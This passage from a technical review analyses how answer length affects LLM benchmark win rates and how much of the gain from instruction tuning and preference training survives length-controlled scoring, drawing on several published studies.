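The evidence about length is better for models tuned on small datasets, because one study reports length for every model. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) trained base models on the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 Turbo criticize and rewrite those answers. Finally, they added NEFTune, which puts random noise into the model's input during training.

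The table gives raw AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates for versions of Llama-2-7B.

| Training | Examples | Raw win rate | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 52,000 | 2.74% | 586 |
| LIMA | 1,000 | 2.74% | 1,360 |
| Longest Alpaca answers | 1,000 | 3.16% | 1,810 |
| Longest answers, rewritten | 1,000 | 6.00% | 1,732 |
| Longest answers, rewritten, with NEFTune | 1,000 | 7.88% | 1,801 |
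| Llama-2-7B-chat | 27,000, plus 3 million preferences | 4.96% | 1,479 |
| Tülu 2 7B with DPO | 326,000, plus 64,000 preferences | 8.20% | 1,663 |

Training on only the longest Alpaca answers instead of all of them tripled the length of the model's answers but raised its win rate by only 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. Rewriting the training answers and adding noise then raised the win rate from 3.16% to 7.88% at almost the same length. In log odds, the first step added 0.15 and the second added 0.96. The pattern was similar for Mistral-7B. Training on the rewritten answers gave it a win rate of 11.7% with answers averaging 1,170 characters, while training on LIMA gave it 6.8% with answers averaging 1,197.

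The researchers also doubled the generation limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. The best Llama model's average answer grew from 1,801 to 2,478 characters, and its win rate went from 7.88% to 7.83%. They take this as evidence that length alone doesn't raise the score.

That test doesn't show how the judge treats ordinary padding, because a higher limit changes only the answers that had reached the old one. At about four characters per token, each of these could grow by some 8,000 characters. If about 8% of the answers ran to the new limit, they would account for the whole increase in the average. Such answers are often repetitive text that never stops, so the result shows only that making runaway answers even longer doesn't help.

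Head-to-head tests at similar lengths are more convincing. When prompted to write more paragraphs, the Mistral model tuned on all of Alpaca averaged 197 tokens, against 184 for the model tuned on the longest answers. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 still preferred the model tuned on the longest answers. The researchers ran a similar test with Llama-2-7B by preventing the other models from stopping before the 150th token. This test is less fair, because a model forced to continue after finishing its answer is likely to add poor text.

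People also preferred the answers of the Llama-2-7B model tuned on the longest answers in 71.0% of 425 judgments against the model tuned on all of Alpaca. The researchers had told them to ignore length, but the answers they compared differed in length, so we can't separate the effect of length from that of quality in this result.

The best lightly tuned model came within 0.3 points of the Tülu model, a difference well within the margin of error, even though Tülu had hundreds of times as much training data. These are raw win rates, and the lightly tuned model wrote slightly more, so it could be somewhat further behind at equal length. GPT-3.5 Turbo had also rewritten the lightly tuned model's training answers, so that model learned partly from a fully tuned assistant. The result shows that a small amount of data can be enough, but that data may be hard to produce without a tuned model.

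### A ranking that length control reverses

Length control can reverse the order of two models with similar scores. Dubois and colleagues report raw and length-controlled win rates for Guanaco 7B and Alpaca 7B, both tuned versions of Meta's original LLaMA-7B.

| | Mean length (characters) | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco 7B | 1,364 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Alpaca 7B | 396 | 2.6% | 5.9% |
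| Guanaco's lead, points | | +0.3 | −3.0 |
| Guanaco's lead, log odds | | +0.11 | −0.74 |

Guanaco's tuning looks slightly better on the raw scores, but Alpaca's looks clearly better on the LC scores. The surviving share, calculated in percentage points, would be −1,000%, which is meaningless because the raw gap is too small to distinguish from zero.

The LC ranking isn't trustworthy either. Alpaca wins very few comparisons, and its answers average about a fifth the length of the baseline's, so the regression has to predict how Alpaca would do at a length it rarely writes. Comparing the two models directly, with one model's answers rewritten to match the other's length, would be a better way to rank them.

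### What the longer answers contain

Whether length control treats a tuned model fairly depends on what its extra words add. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared answers from Llama-2-7B, the same model prompted with URIAL, and Llama-2-7B-chat. GPT-4 Turbo scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table covers 50 open-ended questions, such as requests for advice.

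| Llama-2-7B | Helpfulness | Factuality | Depth | Mean length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no examples | 3.08 | 3.43 | 2.36 | 149 |
| With URIAL | 4.34 | 4.56 | 3.46 | 261 |
| Chat version | 4.94 | 4.62 | 4.72 | 552 |

Prompting closed 95% of the gap in factuality, 68% of the gap in helpfulness and 47% of the gap in depth. The prompted model was thus about as accurate as the chat model but less thorough, and its answers were half as long. A length-controlled win rate would probably remove part of the chat model's advantage in depth.

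A good answer doesn't always need to be long. On a second set of 434 questions about controversial topics, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 98 words and scored 4.37 for helpfulness, while the prompted Llama model averaged 203 words and scored 4.00.

Lake and colleagues then checked whether the chat model's answers left out anything useful. They drew five base-model answers to each question and compared them with the chat model's. The base answers that contained the most information absent from the chat answer tended to be the least helpful. On the controversial questions, the base model usually argued one side, while the chat model more often presented both. A single chat answer often combined useful points that the base model had spread over several answers. This suggests that much of the extra length was content rather than padding.

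They also tried to get the base model to reproduce the chat model's answers. The most successful prompts included a summary of the target answer. On the open-ended questions, the closest of five attempts shared about as many words with the chat answer as two chat answers shared with each other (0.33 against 0.34, where 1 means identical vocabulary). So the base model can write such an answer when the prompt supplies its main points. The test doesn't measure whether the model can choose those points unaided, which is harder.

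### Style levels off before reasoning does

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested tuning on tasks with correct answers by training models on increasing numbers of examples. They used GPT-4o to classify the mistakes Llama 3 models made on grade-school math and multi-step questions. Formatting mistakes leveled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as the training set grew.

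This agrees with the AlpacaEval results, in which a small amount of data teaches a model to write like an assistant. It also shows that those results can miss differences in math ability. The researchers trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 math problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the math model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the math model's 0.24%.

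The judge must have preferred a wrong answer to a correct one on at least 16% of the problems. The math model's accuracy was 31.8 percentage points higher than the LIMA model's, so the math model alone was right on at least 31.8% of the problems, yet the judge failed to pick the LIMA model on only 15.6%.

The comparison doesn't include answer lengths, so length may have contributed. But a length correction doesn't account for whether an answer is right, and an assistant-like style could sway the judge even at equal length. On multi-step questions, the judge did favor the more accurate model, by 57% to 20%, so the problem varies by task. A comparison of lightly and fully tuned models should include accuracy tests for any reasoning skills that matter, alongside the LC win rates.

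## Measuring what preference training adds to instruction tuning

An instruction-tuned model already answers questions and usually stops when it has finished, so preference training has fewer obvious faults to correct. Preference training also tends to make answers longer, so length could explain more of the measured gain at this stage than at any other. In comparisons that report both raw and length-controlled (LC) scores, the share of the raw gain that remains after length control ranges from about 30% to more than 100%, depending on the training method and the test.

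### Why answers get longer

Preference data often favor longer answers slightly. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examines three datasets, in which the longer answer was preferred in 56%, 60% and 63% of the pairs. Reward models trained on these pairs favored length much more strongly. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67.

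Preference training can also push a difference between answers far beyond anything in the data. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this with bold section headings. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. After DPO training to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, it averaged 81.1. Instruction tuning the original model on the three-heading answers alone lowered the average from 5.9 to 4.4. When both answers in each pair had three headings, DPO hardly changed the average from the original 5.9 (6.1).

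Instruction tuning teaches a model to imitate its examples, while DPO moves it toward whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones. If the preferred answers are usually a little longer, DPO may also make the model's answers longer, although this experiment did not test that.

Preference training can also improve quality. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer answers from weak models to answers from even weaker ones. This raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.9 to 26.3, whereas instruction tuning on the preferred answers lowered it to 8.9. Their table gives one AlpacaEval 2 score per model and no answer lengths, so it can't show whether length contributed to these changes.

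### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues tested how much of RLHF's gain they could reproduce by rewarding length. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama-7B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. A penalty kept each model close to its starting point.

The experiments used three datasets. WebGPT has general questions with human preference labels. Stack has technical questions from Stack Exchange, with preferences inferred from upvotes. RLCD has conversations in which a language model was prompted to write both the better and the worse answer.

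In the ordinary runs, the reward came from a reward model trained on the dataset. In the length-only runs, it was

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

where len(y) is the answer's length in tokens and L is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of 78 tokens on WebGPT would earn 0.5, whatever it contained. A set of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models then compared each trained model's answers with the instruction-tuned model's on 500 prompts, without any length correction.

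| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length, instruction-tuned (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length, ordinary PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Mean length, length-only PPO | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Mean length, longest of eight answers | 141 | 249 | 117 |
| Win rate, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only PPO | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

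The length-only reward reproduced three quarters of the gain on WebGPT and all of it on the other two datasets. With 500 prompts, the one- and two-point differences between the two kinds of PPO could easily be due to chance.

On WebGPT and RLCD, the annotators did not simply reward longer answers, as the last row of the table shows. In that test, the researchers took eight answers from the instruction-tuned model and kept the longest. On both datasets, these answers were longer than those from length-only PPO but won far less often, so training for length must have changed the answers in other ways too.

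Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target by writing more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, even though the answers grew to more than 160 tokens. The experiment therefore shows that the language model learned little from these reward models that it didn't learn from a length target. It can't show how much of the gain would remain after controlling for length.

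A second analysis comes closer to answering that question. The researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bin. The gain within bins was 2% of the total increase in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT and Stack figures are uncertain because the answers before and after training barely overlapped in length. With a stronger penalty on moving away from the starting model, the shares were 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack. All these percentages are based on the reward model's scores, which may differ from a judge's preferences.

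One attempted remedy showed that RLHF can improve answers without lengthening them. Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data so that longer answers were no more likely to be preferred, then trained a new reward model. After PPO with this reward, answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before any preference training, and won 57% of comparisons with those from ordinary PPO. On RLCD, answers from the model trained this way won only 44% of the time.

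### Raw and LC gains from the same starting model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) provide the most useful paired scores in *SimPO*. They instruction-tuned the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraChat-200k, a collection of conversations. They then trained each tuned model separately with nine preference methods on the UltraFeedback dataset and scored every version on AlpacaEval 2.0 with the official judge and baseline.

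The table shows some of the results, in percent. The last two columns give the surviving share calculated from these scores.

| Base model and method | Raw, before → after | LC, before → after | Share, points | Share, log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, R-DPO | 6.2 → 12.8 | 8.4 → 17.4 | 136% | 104% |
| Mistral, DPO | 6.2 → 12.5 | 8.4 → 15.1 | 106% | 86% |
| Mistral, SimPO | 6.2 → 20.8 | 8.4 → 21.5 | 90% | 79% |
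| Mistral, CPO | 6.2 → 8.9 | 8.4 → 9.8 | 52% | 43% |
| Mistral, SimPO without length normalization | 6.2 → 13.2 | 8.4 → 11.9 | 50% | 46% |
| Llama, DPO | 4.6 → 15.5 | 6.2 → 18.2 | 110% | 91% |
| Llama, SimPO | 4.6 → 20.3 | 6.2 → 22.0 | 101% | 87% |
| Llama, SLiC-HF | 4.6 → 13.7 | 6.2 → 12.3 | 67% | 63% |

Measured in log odds, between 79% and 91% of the gain from DPO and SimPO remains after length control. The shares are higher when the gain is measured in percentage points, because the length-controlled scores start from a higher level. With 805 instructions, shares could differ by ten or twenty percentage points by chance, especially where the raw gap is small.

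Hu and colleagues found a similar figure for a much larger model. In their length-matched comparison, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 kept 84% of its gain from DPO.

The differences between methods follow how each one treats length. R-DPO adds a term to DPO that discourages the model from exploiting length, and its LC gain on Mistral is larger than its raw gain. SimPO rewards an answer by its average log probability per token. When Meng and colleagues used the total instead, the model produced long, repetitive text, and the surviving share fell from 90% to 50%. The base model, instruction tuning and preference data were the same, so this is good evidence that the training objective can determine how much of a gain is due to length.

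CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's. On Mistral, about half of CPO's raw gain remained after length control, but on Llama its LC gain was larger than its raw gain (4.6 points against 3.5). The share of a method's raw gain that remains can therefore differ greatly between models, particularly when the gains are small.

Meng and colleagues also trained models that their developers had already tuned. These results show what further preference training adds, since the developers may have used some already. Here the average answer lengths are available:

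| Starting model and method | Mean length (characters) | Raw gain, points | LC gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 1,899 → 1,837 | 12.6 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO | 1,899 → 1,825 | 15.2 | 18.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, SimPO | 1,571 → 1,833 | 27.8 | 21.3 |

After preference training, Llama's answers became slightly shorter, and length control increased its gains. Gemma's answers became 17% longer, and length control removed about a quarter of its gain. Both adjustments are in the direction expected with a judge that favors longer answers. The Llama result also shows that preference training doesn't always lengthen answers.

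Preference training that raises a model's LC win rate may still lower its scores on other tasks. The instruction-tuned Mistral model solved 28.1% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, but 21.8% after DPO and 22.2% after SimPO. KTO, another preference method, raised the score to 38.5%, although its LC win rate was lower than DPO's or SimPO's.

### When raw scores rise and LC scores fall

Preference training can raise a very small model's raw win rate while lowering its LC win rate. Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, applied eight preference methods to Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Six of them raised its raw win rate, but five of those six lowered its LC win rate. DPO, for example, raised the raw win rate from 32.9% to 34.4% and lowered the LC win rate from 16.4% to 15.0%.

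Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the judge's preference for longer answers. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the largest raw gain was 3.1 points. One of the five LC declines was only 0.02 points. The six results also aren't independent, because they all share the same starting score. If that score was by chance too low on the raw scale or too high on the LC scale, the measured change for every method would be affected.

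The choice of baseline is also a problem. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' answers with those of text-davinci-003, the baseline from AlpacaEval's first version. Length control halved the starting model's win rate, which suggests that most of its answers were longer than the baseline's. If so, the regression had few answers of similar length on which to base its prediction. The safest reading is that none of the eight methods produced a clear improvement, although six would have looked successful on raw scores alone.

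### When longer answers are part of the aim

Instruction data can lengthen answers more than preference data does. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (September 2026), Sencar, Beka and colleagues added about 2,800 expert-curated instruction examples and 5,400 preference pairs to an existing training pipeline for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They wanted the model to give answers consistent with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions.

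They trained one model without the new data, one with the new instruction examples, and one with both the examples and the preference pairs. All three also went through the pipeline's ordinary instruction tuning and preference training. Three experts who had helped define the framework then compared the models' answers to 150 questions without knowing which model wrote them.

Training on the new instruction examples more than doubled the average answer length, from 152 words to 340. The experts preferred the model trained on them in 51.3% of judgments and the original in 14.4%; the rest were ties or joint failures. The difference in length correlated with which model won, with a coefficient of 0.355.

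Sencar and colleagues argue that added length "may partially reflect the intended alignment effect". The experts' guidelines emphasize completeness and reasoning, and the framework calls for context and the views of different scholars, all of which take more words. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out a preference for verbosity.

The correlation would be positive under either explanation, so it can't tell us which is right. A better test would be to have experts compare the new model's answers with shortened versions of the same answers. Until someone does that, we won't know whether a length-controlled score for this model leaves out much of what the data were designed to teach.

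Adding the preference pairs left the average length almost unchanged, at 335 words. The experts preferred the model trained with them in 28.0% of judgments and the model without them in 20.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Length probably does not explain the small lead, because the averages were nearly equal, although the median answer grew from 260 words to 289. These figures measure the value of adding 5,400 pairs to a pipeline that already had about 190,000, so they are weak evidence about preference training as a whole.

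### Training with and without length control

Another way to test whether a gain depends on length is to discourage long answers during training. Weng, Bi and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, also from September 2026. They call the model they started from "Base", but it appears to have already been tuned as an assistant.

The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. Training then reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged the others. The length-controlled version, called QGLAS, also gave the better answers a bonus if they were shorter than the better answers' average length, but gave poor answers no bonus for being short.

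The researchers scored the models on Arena-Hard v2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, then recalculated the scores with the benchmark's regression term for length. The last column shows the mean output length across Arena-Hard's two sets of prompts and a separate instruction-following test.

| Qwen3-4B | Hard prompts, uncorrected | Hard prompts, LC | Creative writing, uncorrected | Creative writing, LC | Mean output (tokens) |
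|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.6 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 3,792 |
| Trained without length control | 21.0 | 16.6 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 4,207 |
| Trained with QGLAS | 20.4 | 17.3 | 50.5 | 48.3 | 2,845 |

When training did not control for length, 86% of the gain on creative writing remained after correcting for length, but only 29% of the gain on hard prompts did. The shares are similar in log odds, at 84% and 33%. The model, judge and training were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the prompts. The remaining gain on hard prompts is uncertain because the interval for the trained model's corrected score, 15.2 to 18.0, begins just above the starting model's score of 15.0.

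QGLAS produced about the same scores as ordinary training with 32% fewer tokens, and its output was also shorter than the starting model's, so the gain on creative writing didn't require a longer total output. However, the token counts include the reasoning before the final answer. QGLAS could have shortened the reasoning while leaving the final answers as long as before, or longer. That may be why the correction still lowered its score on hard prompts by 3 points. Reporting the length of the final answers separately would show whether they got shorter.

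The choice of reward also matters. On IFBench, the instruction-following test, ordinary training with the learned reward model lowered the score from 29.2 to 26.9. When Weng and colleagues instead used a language model to grade answers against a rubric, the IFBench score rose to 33.1, but the uncorrected creative-writing score reached only 28.9.

The share of the gain from preference training that remains at equal length varies, so a single percentage would be misleading. For DPO and SimPO with UltraFeedback, at least three quarters of the gain on AlpacaEval 2.0 remains. For CPO on Mistral and SimPO without length normalization, about half remains. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, most of the improvement in creative writing remains, but the improvement on hard prompts may be close to zero.
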